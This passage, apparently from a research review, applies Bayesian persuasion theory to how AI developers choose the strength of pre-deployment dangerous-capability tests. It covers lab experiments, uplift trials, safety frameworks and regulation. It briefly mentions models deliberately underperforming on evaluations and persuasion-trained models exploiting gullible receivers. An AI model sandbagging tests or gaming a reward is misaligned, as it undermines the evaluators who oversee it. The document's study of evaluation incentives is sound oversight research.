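| Exactly 0.1 | No informative test needed | 0.17 | 0.667 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.15 | No informative test needed | 0.08 | 0.632 |
| Between 0 and 0.2 | Fully revealing | 0 | 0.600 |

In both uncertain cases, a developer with a prior of 0.4 designs its test for the strictest possible approver. Lowering the posterior after a clearance from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces the clearance rate by only a few percentage points, while a posterior of 0.10 would leave half the approvers in the second row unconvinced.

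A small chance that the approver is strict can be enough to make a developer choose a stronger test. Suppose the approver's threshold is probably 0.1 but might be 0.01. For any prior above 0.1, the developer will design its test to meet the 0.01 threshold if the chance of facing it is more than 1 in 11. An approver might therefore get stronger tests by not disclosing its exact threshold, though this would also make it harder for developers to plan.

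*Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) proves general results for a sender who does not know the receiver's threshold. The state varies continuously, and here it could represent the severity of a model's dangerous abilities. If the approver cares about expected severity and the distribution of possible thresholds has a single peak, the developer's best test reports the exact severity of the worst models and gives all the others the same clearance.

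They also find that the sender reveals less when receivers become more willing to accept. This extends the earlier result about stricter approvers to thresholds that the developer does not know. Their results also limit how widely the extremes found by Lewis and Sappington, and by Johnson and Myatt, apply. Revealing everything or nothing is best for every prior, and however much the sender cares about the receiver, only if the receiver's alternatives follow an exponential distribution.

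Kolotilin and colleagues also show that a sender reveals more when it puts more weight on the receiver's welfare, if the distribution of thresholds meets a condition that many familiar distributions satisfy. Liability acts somewhat like this weight. It changes the test only when L passes 1 if the threshold is known, but can change it gradually if the threshold is unknown. At a prior of 0.4 and with the mostly lenient approvers described above, the developer runs no test until L reaches about 0.56. The test it chooses has a miss rate of 0.75 at L = 0.6, 0.21 at L = 0.8 and zero once L reaches 1.

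### Tests that cost money

Without costs or liability, a developer whose model already looks safe is indifferent between running an irrelevant test and running none. Any testing cost makes it strictly prefer no test. A fixed cost can also stop a developer from testing a model that looks dangerous. If a test costs a quarter of the gain from deployment, the developer will not run one when its prior probability that the model is dangerous is above about 0.775, because the chance of a clearance is too low. Stronger suspicion then leads to stronger tests only up to a point, after which the developer abandons the model.

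A test's cost may also depend on how much it reveals. Gentzkow and Kamenica later model the cost as proportional to the expected fall in uncertainty, measured from a fixed reference belief. One measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain and highest when both answers are equally likely. They show that the concave closure still gives the best test once the cost is included in the payoff curve.

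They apply this to the prosecutor and the judge, at three levels of a cost parameter k:

- With k = 0, the best investigation is the familiar one, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants.
- With k = 2, it incriminates 72% of the guilty and 31% of the innocent, and the judge convicts 43%.
- With k = 10, the prosecutor does not investigate, and the judge acquits everyone.

At k = 2, the prosecutor no longer chooses a test that can prove innocence with certainty, so an acquitted defendant still has a probability of about 0.15 of being guilty. Higher costs always produce weaker tests in this example. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that a higher cost can never produce a strictly more informative test when the best test at each cost is unique, although it can sometimes benefit the receiver by changing what the sender investigates.

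The same kind of cost changes the errors that an AI developer prefers. With the cost measured in entropy from the shared prior of 0.4 and k = 1, the developer's best test has a miss rate of about 14% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%, and the chance of deployment falls from 0.667 to 0.548. Clearances must still reach the threshold, but the developer gains nothing from proving that a model is dangerous, so it no longer seeks certainty about flagged models. The earlier prediction that developers will eliminate false alarms therefore holds only if doing so adds little to the cost of the test.

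### Developers that already know something

A developer may have learned something about its model before the official test. Unlike open disagreement, this private knowledge gives the approver a reason to draw inferences about what the developer knows from its choice of test, including a refusal to test.

Suppose the approver initially puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 0.05 and knows that there are two kinds of developer. Four in five have reassuring private evidence and put the probability at 0.01. The others have worrying evidence and put it at 0.21. If the approver expects no developer to test, it learns nothing from a refusal, so its estimate stays at 0.05 and it approves every model. But if it takes a refusal as a sign of worrying evidence, its estimate rises to 0.21 and it blocks the model. Both kinds of developer then accept even a perfect test, which gives them deployment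 chances of 0.99 and 0.79.

Either pattern can sustain itself. The suspicion in the second is reasonable because a worried developer gains more by avoiding the test. A norm of testing could therefore lead developers of safe-looking models to run strong tests that the basic threshold model predicts they would avoid.

Silence about private results can be damaging too. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), a sender who may or may not have information discloses good signals and conceals bad ones. The receiver becomes more pessimistic when it hears nothing, and more so if the sender was likely to be informed. Suppose a developer runs a perfect private test with probability p and publishes only reassuring results. At a prior of 0.05, silence raises the approver's belief to

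0.05 / [0.05 + 0.95(1 − p)].

This exceeds 0.1 when p is above about 0.53. An approver who thinks the developer has probably tested the model should then refuse deployment if the developer reports no result, even though it would have permitted deployment if it knew the developer had not run a test.

Private knowledge can lead to stronger tests, because confident developers want to stand out. Jiang reports that Jonas Hedlund found this pattern when tests are free and there are two states. In the equilibria that survive a standard restriction on the receiver's beliefs, either the choice of test reveals what the sender knows or every sender chooses a fully revealing test. But Jiang also cites a later finding that weaker tests can survive when the receiver has only a few possible actions, such as approving or refusing. In the examples Jiang discusses, a bad result still proves the bad state,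 as a flag from Test A does.

In Jiang's own model, testing costs can reverse the pattern. The cost of a test depends on how much it costs to produce good news and bad news. If good news is not too costly compared with bad news, every sender except the least confident runs a stronger test than it would if its private information were public. If good news is much more costly, confident senders face the highest testing costs because they expect more good news. Different senders may then choose the same test, which can be weaker than the one an uninformed sender would choose.

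A model's failure at a dangerous task is good news for its developer, but it is unclear whether a failure takes more resources to evaluate than a success. A failed attempt may use the whole budget of time and computing power, while a successful one may end early but need checking by experts.

More informative tests can also discourage participation. In a model by Kartik and colleagues, people who partly know their own quality decide whether to take a costly test, and the market pays them according to its estimate of that quality. The more confident people take the test. The least confident of them benefits from being grouped with the rest, and expects a more informative test to remove more of that benefit. As a result, fewer people take the test when it becomes more informative.

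This gives an outside evaluator that charges for tests a reason to offer weak ones. In the extreme case, a monopolist sells a test that reveals nothing, and everyone buys it to avoid being seen to refuse. The market in this model pays more for every improvement in its belief, so the result may not hold for a developer that cares only about one threshold. It is still a reason for caution about schemes in which developers choose whether to pay for an evaluation.

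### Approvers that run their own tests

When an approver has its own test, the developer can respond by testing less, so the approver may not end up better informed. Suppose the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 0.4, and the approver always runs a free test with a miss rate of 1/4 and no false alarms. A clearance from that test alone would lower the probability to about 0.14, so the developer still has to provide some evidence.

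If the two tests' errors are independent, the developer's test can miss as many as 2/3 of dangerous models, compared with 1/6 when the approver had no test. Together, the tests miss 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 of dangerous models, the same share as Test A alone. The approver's loss for 300 models is still 180, and its own test has only replaced part of the developer's testing.

The approver benefits only if its test is better than what the developer would have provided. If the approver's test has a miss rate of 1/12, the developer does no testing and the approver's loss falls to 90. A test can also help by surprising the developer. If the developer chose Test A without expecting a second test, an approver's test with a miss rate of 1/4 would cut the number of dangerous models deployed from 20 to 5 and the loss to 45, but a developer would soon learn to expect the second test.

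*Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger, 2020) shows that a certifier that runs its test only when it needs to may get less information from applicants if it cannot commit to how much it will find out for itself. Such a certifier may even prefer a more expensive or less accurate test.

The threshold model can produce a similar result. Suppose any test the developer runs costs it 0.1, and the approver can run a perfect test at a cost of 0.45 per model. If the developer provides no test results at a prior of 0.4, the approver runs its own test, because the cost is less than the expected loss of 0.60 from holding back every model. The developer then has a 0.60 chance of deployment without running a test. A test strong enough to avoid the approver's follow-up would raise that chance only to 0.63, a gain of 0.03 for a cost of 0.1.

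If the approver's test costs 0.65 instead, the approver will hold back any model submitted without evidence. The developer therefore has to test, and chooses a miss rate of about 0.12 so that the approver will not run a follow-up test after a clearance. The approver's expected loss is 0.42 per model, compared with 0.45 when its test is cheaper. The approver could achieve a similar effect by promising never to test a model submitted without evidence, if the developer believed the promise.

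Independent information can also give a developer less reason to misrepresent its AI system. In another model by Kartik and colleagues, a sender can exaggerate a favourable report, but doing so reduces its overall payoff. When the receiver has better independent information, the sender expects that information to correct more of any false impression, so it exaggerates less. This result requires the sender's benefit to rise in proportion to the receiver's belief. When the benefit depends on belief in other ways, including some that involve a threshold, better independent information can make exaggeration more attractive.

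## Laboratory experiments on how people choose what a test reveals

Experimenters can set what a sender privately knows, which tests are available and what the sender wants, all of which researchers rarely know outside the laboratory. Most experiments on Bayesian persuasion use coloured balls or cards. The receiver tries to guess the colour of one drawn at random. Most of the balls are blue, but the sender earns money whenever the receiver guesses red. A red ball corresponds to a harmless AI model, a blue ball to a dangerous one, and a guess of red to permission to deploy.

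### Commit, revise, guess

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) reports an experiment in which a receiver guessed the color of a ball drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess and so should have guessed red when the probability of red was at least 1/2. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red, correctly or not.

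In each round, the sender first chose how often to send the messages "red", "blue" or "no message" for each colour of ball, and the receiver saw this plan. The sender then learned the ball's colour and could secretly revise the plan. The message came from the original plan with probability ρ and from the revised one otherwise, so a higher ρ meant the sender was more committed to the original plan. After seeing the message, the receiver guessed the colour. The experiment set ρ to 0.2, 0.8 or 1, with no revision stage at 1. Some senders could send any message, while others could only tell the truth or send no message.

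Theory predicts that commitment makes senders reveal more if they can lie and less if they can't. When senders can lie and usually aren't bound by their plans, receivers should ignore them. With full commitment, the sender's best plan is to say "red" for every red ball and half the blue ones, which leaves the receiver indifferent. Senders who can neither lie nor commit should end up revealing everything, because receivers will take silence as bad news. With full commitment, they can stay silent about every red ball and half the blue ones, which makes silence just persuasive enough.

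The experimenters measured informativeness as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make. This correlation is 0 for a plan that reveals nothing and 1 for a fully revealing one.

| Rule | | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any message allowed | Predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Truth or silence only | Predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
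| | Observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The 384 participants, all New York University undergraduates, played 25 paid rounds with changing partners. The table covers the last ten rounds. Commitment changed informativeness in the predicted direction under both rules, but the change was only about two thirds of the predicted size when senders could lie and about a quarter when they could not.

Senders also broke their commitments when they could. With ρ at 0.8 and lying allowed, the original plans had an informativeness of 0.43 and the revised ones 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this, since they responded much less to the announced plan when ρ was low.

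Much of the gap between theory and behaviour came from senders who planned as if they had no power to commit. Fréchette and colleagues call these senders commitment-blind. At ρ = 0.8, about 30% of choices fitted this description when lying was allowed. These senders planned to say "red" whatever the colour, which gives a rational receiver no reason to listen. Under the truth-or-silence rule, the same mistake accounted for 33% of choices and led senders to reveal nearly everything.

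In theory, a rule against lying should make no difference to how much receivers learn when senders have full commitment. In the experiment, the rule more than doubled informativeness, from 0.34 to 0.77. For AI testing, this suggests that making results hard to forge could help more than the theory implies, at least when developers don't fully exploit their freedom to design the test.

### Stricter receivers and stronger tests

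The threshold model predicts that a stricter approver gets a stronger test. The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment that directly examined this prediction, with 72 participants and full commitment. Receivers still earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so they should have guessed red only when its probability was at least 3/4. This is like lowering the deployment threshold t from 0.5 to 0.25, which reduces the best miss rate from 1/2 to 1/6.

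Because the receiver's payoffs had changed, the experimenters compared the two groups with a different measure, the gap between the average posterior for red balls and the average posterior for blue ones. This gap rose from 0.30 to 0.42, while theory predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. Senders responded in the right direction, but by about a third of the predicted amount. Many chose nearly optimal tests. A smaller group chose tests that would have persuaded a rational receiver under the old threshold but not under the new one.

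The experiment gives less support to the prediction that senders will eliminate false alarms. Fréchette and colleagues presented preliminary results for the original threshold in 2017. Senders with full commitment and freedom to lie sent "red" for 44% of blue balls, fairly close to the predicted 50%. But they sent it for only 74% of red balls, while the best plan would have sent it for all of them. The other 26% are like harmless models that a developer's own test fails to clear. Confusion probably explains some of these cases, since 14 of the 26 percentage points came from senders using the third message, which was redundant under these rules.

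### Simpler menus and more practice

Senders come closer to the theory when they choose from a short list of tests. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) offered senders three "detectors" for a box of three red and seven blue balls. The first always identified the colour, the second sent no signal, and the third identified every red ball but reported 20% of the blue balls as red. Receivers again needed a probability of at least 1/2 to guess red. A red signal from the third detector raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.68, so the sender could expect to win 44% of the time with it, 30% with the first and 0% with the second.

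The 92 participants in this treatment, students at the University of Arizona, played 30 rounds. Senders chose the noisy detector 66% of the time, the perfect one about 25% and the silent one 9%. Wu and Ye measure informativeness as the chance that a rational receiver guesses correctly. That chance would have been 86% if every sender had chosen the noisy detector, and it was actually 87.9%. Receivers followed the noisy detector's red signal 86% of the time. When the sender revealed nothing, receivers made the rational guess, blue, 88% of the time.

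Most senders therefore made the test less informative when the default was against them. But none of the detectors they could choose left the receiver exactly indifferent, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have gone as far as the theory predicts.

In *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, Nguyen (2017) gave senders two red and three blue cards to place in red or blue envelopes. The receiver saw how the sender had filled the envelopes, then guessed the color of the card in one chosen at random. If a sender puts both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes, a card in a red envelope has a 1/2 chance of being red. With both red cards and only one blue one in red envelopes, that chance rises to 2/3, but the receiver sees a red envelope 60% of the time instead of 80%. This more cautious choice pays the sender more if receivers who are indifferent between the two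 colors guess red less than three quarters of the time, and Nguyen treats it as the optimal strategy.

In pilot sessions with six strategies and 16 paid rounds, senders appeared to choose at random. Nguyen then cut the list to four strategies, increased the paid rounds to 80 and showed senders the average payoff from each strategy. In these sessions, which had 84 participants, the share of optimal choices rose to about 70% by the end. Receivers behaved as predicted in 91% of rounds. AI developers can't learn a good test design through dozens of quick repetitions, because they make only a few major release decisions and never see what their rejected designs would have earned. They can, however, hire analysts to work one out.

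Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, studied recommendations to two receivers who each had to decide whether to work on a project. The project was equally likely to be good or bad, and a good project was always recommended. The recommendation plans differed in how often they also recommended a bad one. In the version where both receivers saw the same recommendation and gained from working together, the payoffs imply that a receiver who expected the other to follow the recommendation should do so only if the project had at least a 0.64 probability of being good. A favourable recommendation raised that probability to 0.84 under the most cautious plan, 0.68 under the middle one and 0.58 under the most aggressive.

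Across all versions of the first experiment, which had 432 participants and computerised senders, receivers followed 78 to 90% of the recommendations that, in theory, they should have followed. They also followed 66% of the recommendations from plans so aggressive that, in theory, they should have ignored them. In a second experiment with 360 participants, human senders chose the plan. Their median choice was the middle plan, as the theory predicts, and when they chose wrongly, they tended to choose the aggressive one. They knew that aggressive plans would persuade fewer receivers, but underestimated the difference.

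### Senders whom the default already favours

A developer whose model already looks safe should avoid any test that could change the approver's mind. Most experiments cannot check this, because without information the receiver makes the guess the sender does not want. Wu and Ye's second treatment, with 105 participants, is an exception because it added a second sender who earned money when the receiver guessed blue. If the first sender revealed nothing, the probability of blue stayed at 0.7, and the second sender could win for certain by also revealing nothing.

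Only 33% of second senders in this position revealed nothing. Another 39% chose a detector that exposed 80% of red balls, which reduced their chance of winning from 100% to 76%, and 29% chose a perfect detector, which reduced it to 70%. In the last ten rounds, the share who revealed nothing rose to 49%. These percentages are imprecise because they seem to be based on only about 180 choices in all and 43 in the last ten rounds. Still, withholding seems harder to learn than blurring. Some participants may have felt that a sender is supposed to send something, or may have enjoyed using the detector, but neither reason would matter much to a company with a product to release.

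The treatment also tested whether an opposing second sender makes the first sender more honest. In theory, the first sender should switch to the perfect detector, because otherwise the second sender can cast doubt on the results. First senders used the noisy detector less often, about 48% of the time instead of 66%, but they still used it more than any other. The chance that a rational receiver would guess correctly rose from 87.9% to 95.6%, and nearly three quarters of that gain came from the second sender's own information. If the same holds for AI, an outside evaluator with an interest in finding danger would help mainly through its own tests, and less by changing which tests the developer runs.

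### What it takes to persuade real receivers

Fréchette and colleagues examined receivers most closely in a version of their experiment with full commitment, two messages and 70 participants. Receivers guessed red only 57% of the time when the probability of red was above 1/2, and 11% of the time when it was below 1/2. They responded to a message's wording as well as its value as evidence. When the probability of red was at least 1/2, they guessed red 62% of the time after a message labelled "red" but only 38% of the time after one labelled "blue".

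Individual receivers differed widely from these averages. Nearly nine in ten made at least four fifths of their guesses as if they had a personal threshold. Only a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the one a Bayesian receiver's choices would have implied. Some of the others demanded too much evidence and some too little.

It is hard to tell from such choices whether a receiver wants a safety margin or has miscalculated. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which reanalyses earlier experiments by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, warns that choices between two options do not show exactly what people believe. Someone who refuses to guess red at a true probability of 0.55 may want more certainty, or may think the probability is 0.45. Ziegler asked participants for their beliefs and found that they updated slightly too little after a favourable recommendation. Many were also risk-averse,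 which would make them demand a margin even if their beliefs were correct.

Resentment may also affect how receivers respond. Au and Li (2018) let senders choose the receiver's posteriors directly, so receivers didn't need to apply Bayes's rule, but they still responded less than predicted. According to Wu and Ye, Au and Li attribute this to reciprocity, in which receivers see a sender who provides little information as unkind and punish the sender by ignoring the advice. However, Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019), in *Incentives or Persuasion?*, found that people were less demanding when a principal tried to influence them with information than with money.

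Receivers can also be worse than senders at judging a manipulated test. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a researcher could use private information to select a favourable sample and win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly. This resembles a developer choosing convenient test tasks without telling the approver how it chose them.

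When receivers are sceptical, a sender does better with a message that does more than leave them just indifferent. Against the receivers in Fréchette and colleagues' main experiment, a sender who was free to lie would have earned most with an informativeness of 0.60, rather than the predicted 0.50. That means sending "red" for about 37% of blue balls instead of half, so that a "red" message raises the probability of red to 0.57. The average sender chose a plan with an informativeness below 0.50.

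For an AI developer, the same scepticism could have a larger effect. Suppose an approver's official deployment threshold t is 0.1, but in practice the approver requires a posterior of 0.05. At a prior of 0.4, this lowers the developer's best miss rate from 1/6 to about 0.08, just as the threat of a follow-up test does. The approver's loss for 300 models then falls from 180 to about 85. If the developer controls the miss rate through repeated attempts, and a dangerous model succeeds in 20% of them, the developer would need twelve attempts instead of nine. The approver would also refuse an untested model with a prior of 0.07, which would be accepted under the official threshold. The developer would have to test that model, though a weak test with a miss rate of 0.70 would be enough.

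The margin only slightly reduces the developer's chance of deployment, from 0.667 to 0.632 at a prior of 0.4. The developer should therefore choose the stronger test if it sees more than about a 5% chance that the approver will refuse at 0.1, assuming that 0.05 would certainly be enough. Margins reduce laboratory senders' chance of success much more. With one red ball in three, raising the receiver's probability of red from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the best possible rate of persuasion from 2/3 to 4/9.

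### Language models as senders

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used language models as both senders and receivers. The senders, which included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, wrote arguments about disputed claims, many taken from online debates. The receiver, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stated how much it agreed with the claim. Cheng and You measured the persuasion gain, meaning how far the receiver's stance moved in the sender's favour.

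Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 achieved larger gains. Reinforcement learning also raised the gains of a three-billion-parameter model to a level comparable with those of much larger models. To check the receiver, 45 people reviewed 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama model. Their assessments indicated that the receiver's changes of mind were mostly reasonable in direction and size.

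Although Cheng and You base their framework on Bayesian persuasion, they measured skill at arguing, which is a different skill from choosing a test. During training, the sender was given the true state before it wrote anything, and it did not have to commit to a disclosure plan in advance. Its reward depended on persuading the receiver, whether or not a rational receiver would have been persuaded. A model could therefore score well by exploiting a gullible receiver, which the theory rules out by assuming that the receiver is rational.

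*Information Bargaining* (2025) stays closer to the theory by having OpenAI's o3 play an abstract game in which the sender earned 1 if the receiver took a certain action and 0 otherwise, whatever the state. But the instructions described the model as "self-interested" and caring only about its own payoff. Experiments of this kind can test whether a model finds the best strategy for a given goal, but they reveal little about which goals it would pursue when designing a real safety test.

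### What the experiments leave out

In the human experiments, too, researchers assign the participants' motives. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that laboratory tests of the theory have generally involved senders whose preferences were known. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed red, so the experiments can show whether people pursue that goal competently, but not whether AI developers care mainly about permission to deploy.

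The participants were mostly students, who typically earned between $17 and $37, or about €26 in Ziegler's experiments. A wrong guess cost the receiver a dollar or two at most and harmed nobody else. Still, some senders seemed reluctant to mislead. When Fréchette and colleagues allowed senders only to tell the truth or stay silent and set ρ at 0.8, 22% of choices were consistent with an aversion to lying. That share could be higher among people who believe a missed danger might kill someone, or lower in a company where many employees share responsibility for the test.

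None of these experiments included an advertising payoff, so no sender could earn money both from a guess of red and from convincing the receiver that the ball was blue. The prediction that a large enough prize reverses the best test therefore remains untested. An experiment could easily test this by paying the sender $2 for a guess of red and $4 whenever the probability of blue reached 0.8. If the theory is right, senders should then switch from tests that miss some blue balls to tests that report some red balls as blue.

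*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* also shows how to study real senders without assuming what they want. It proves that a set of observed choices is consistent with Bayesian persuasion exactly when it satisfies two conditions, one of which is that the receiver could not have done better by consistently replacing one action with another. Checking this for AI would require records of many release decisions and of whether each model had the dangerous capability.

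## Published evidence on how strongly developers test

No AI developer has published such records of its release decisions. The available evidence comes from individual test results, reviews of developers' safety policies, and the rules on who may test what.

### How much elicitation changes a score

Two evaluators can get very different scores from the same model. Barnett and Thiergart give an example in which new software raised a model's success rate at hacking tasks from 5% to 71%. Suppose a test draws ten such tasks at random from a large set and flags the model if it completes any of them. An evaluator using the old software would miss the model about 60% of the time, and one using the new software would miss it about four times in a million, though both could truthfully report that they ran ten hacking tasks.

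A much newer model, Mythos 5.1, also did better on the longer version of Anthropic's RNA test, which included graded reports from earlier attempts. This improvement may overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the people who graded the reports already knew the right answers. An attacker would have to get similar feedback from experiments.

Elicitation also depends on the user. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 77 beginners in a laboratory access to leading AI models for eight weeks. Their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This suggests that hours and tokens are poor measures of how well someone has drawn out a model's ability, though extra use may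 still have helped, since the heavy users may have been the ones who were struggling.

### When a low score limits the risk

A low score describes how a model performed under the evaluators' conditions, and even under those conditions a few failures prove little. If a model fails all n independent attempts, the result rules out success rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, which is 31% for eight attempts and 3% for a hundred. If the true rate were 3%, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would very probably succeed at least once.

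To draw conclusions about attackers, evaluators also have to elicit at least as much capability from the model as an attacker could, including one who works around its refusals, trains it further or uses tools that appear after release. The model must not be deliberately underperforming, because then even repeated failures would not show that it lacks the ability. The task must also be essential to an attacker. Anthropic makes this claim about its RNA test when it calls the test "necessary but insufficient". If this is right, a model that truly cannot do the task lacks the CB-2 capability, but a model that can do it may still lack other things that capability requires.

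Under these conditions, an easy test can be enough to clear a weak model. A test of a basic skill that every dangerous model must have would, like Test B in the earlier comparison, miss almost no dangerous models but flag many harmless ones. If a model doesn't show that skill, its developer has little reason to run a harder test. Judging whether developers test too weakly therefore requires knowing what their models can do, as well as how difficult the tests are.

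### What developers promise to do

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, which is the most risk they will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Risk tolerance is the closest thing in a framework to the deployment threshold t. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Under many of them, the company "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Under several, the company judges risk by comparison with competitors, so standards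 could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

The review graded written commitments, and a company could test more or less thoroughly than it has committed to, so a low score does not prove that it tests weakly. A framework also covers many models, so it provides little evidence about whether a developer tests more strongly when a particular model looks more dangerous.

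System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, are better suited to that question because they describe individual tests. An audit across developers would have to record, for every test, the number of attempts, the tools, the human comparison group, and whether the developer set the warning score before seeing the result.

### How firms can avoid producing risk information

Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe how firms control what others learn about the risks of their products. They divide the practices into four groups:

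- influencing what research happens and how,
- controlling who sees the results, inside the firm as well as outside,
- shaping how far people trust and how they interpret the evidence, and
- avoiding or limiting any recognition of the risk.

The persuasion model covers only the first of these, because it assumes the developer reports results truthfully and the approver interprets them correctly. For an AI developer, the first might mean paying for multiple-choice biology quizzes but never for a laboratory trial. The second matters more for AI than for an industry with an outside licensing body, because the approver often works for the AI developer. The parallels show that firms have done such things and could do them again, but they don't show how often AI developers do them.

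*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have an incentive to suppress documentation of dangers unless the law requires them to keep it and outsiders examine it.

In the threshold model, this incentive could undo the effect of liability. In the earlier example, a developer with a prior of 0.05 loses 2 if it deploys a dangerous model, and it prefers a perfect test (an expected payoff of 0.95) to none (0.90). If courts make it pay only for dangers it knew about, its expected payoff without a test rises to 1, so it avoids the test. Liability that depends on knowledge therefore gives the developer the same incentive as no liability, unless courts also penalise failure to test.

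Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy response, from protecting whistleblowers to requiring firms to run experiments. One of these, limiting confidentiality, would let outsiders see more of what a firm finds. Another, expanding the legal privileges that can keep an internal investigation's findings out of court, would make a firm less afraid to investigate but could reduce what outsiders see.

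### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with the physical work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their experiment is much closer to the real danger than a quiz is. They ran it in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

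Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to have the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Participants then worked alone, over 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

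The preregistered main outcome was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). More of those with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session. Because the team made several comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

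Results on other measures favored AI more consistently. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, the team designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong.

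How much the main result can reassure an approver depends on how likely the trial was to miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to finish, which would have given the trial about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the completion rate from about 7% to 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

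These figures imply miss rates of 64% and 27%. Suppose the approver starts with a prior of 0.4 that AI has an effect of a given size, and the trial has the usual false-alarm rate of 5%. Learning only that the result was not significant would leave a posterior of 0.31 for a doubling and 0.16 for a tripling. The exact counts, which leaned slightly against AI, lower these to roughly 0.22 and 0.10. If the trial had worked as planned, a non-significant result would have lowered the posterior to about 0.07, low enough for an approver with t = 0.1 to rely on it.

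The pooled estimate is stronger evidence against a very large average effect, since it makes anything above 2.6-fold unlikely. But the effect on the most able or best-equipped users could differ greatly from the average, and a catastrophe may need only one group to succeed. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Specialised tools or better prompting could help users more, and the trial included no model released after August 2025. It also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

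### Who chooses the test

In most cases the developer still decides how strongly to test. The rules that come closest to requiring strong tests are in the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that the Code expects evaluators to have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, which may include access to a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release, and signatories should also engage independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model. Signatories have been expected to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcement in August 2026.

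The Code mostly regulates what goes into a test and does not specify an acceptable miss rate. A developer could meet its standards and still choose tasks that reveal little. The developer also does not have to use an outside evaluator for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. This exemption saves effort where the danger is probably low, but it relies on the model's apparent safety, which an outside test might have called into question.

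California's SB 53 relies on developers' own promises. A developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks. The state can fine it up to $1 million each time it violates that framework. This gives a cautious developer a reason to keep its framework vague, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires more detailed frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in checking compliance with the law by requiring large developers to hire a third party for an annual audit.

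The US federal government tests models but does not license them. In May 2026, the body now called CAISSI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). Its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses that the companies later fixed.

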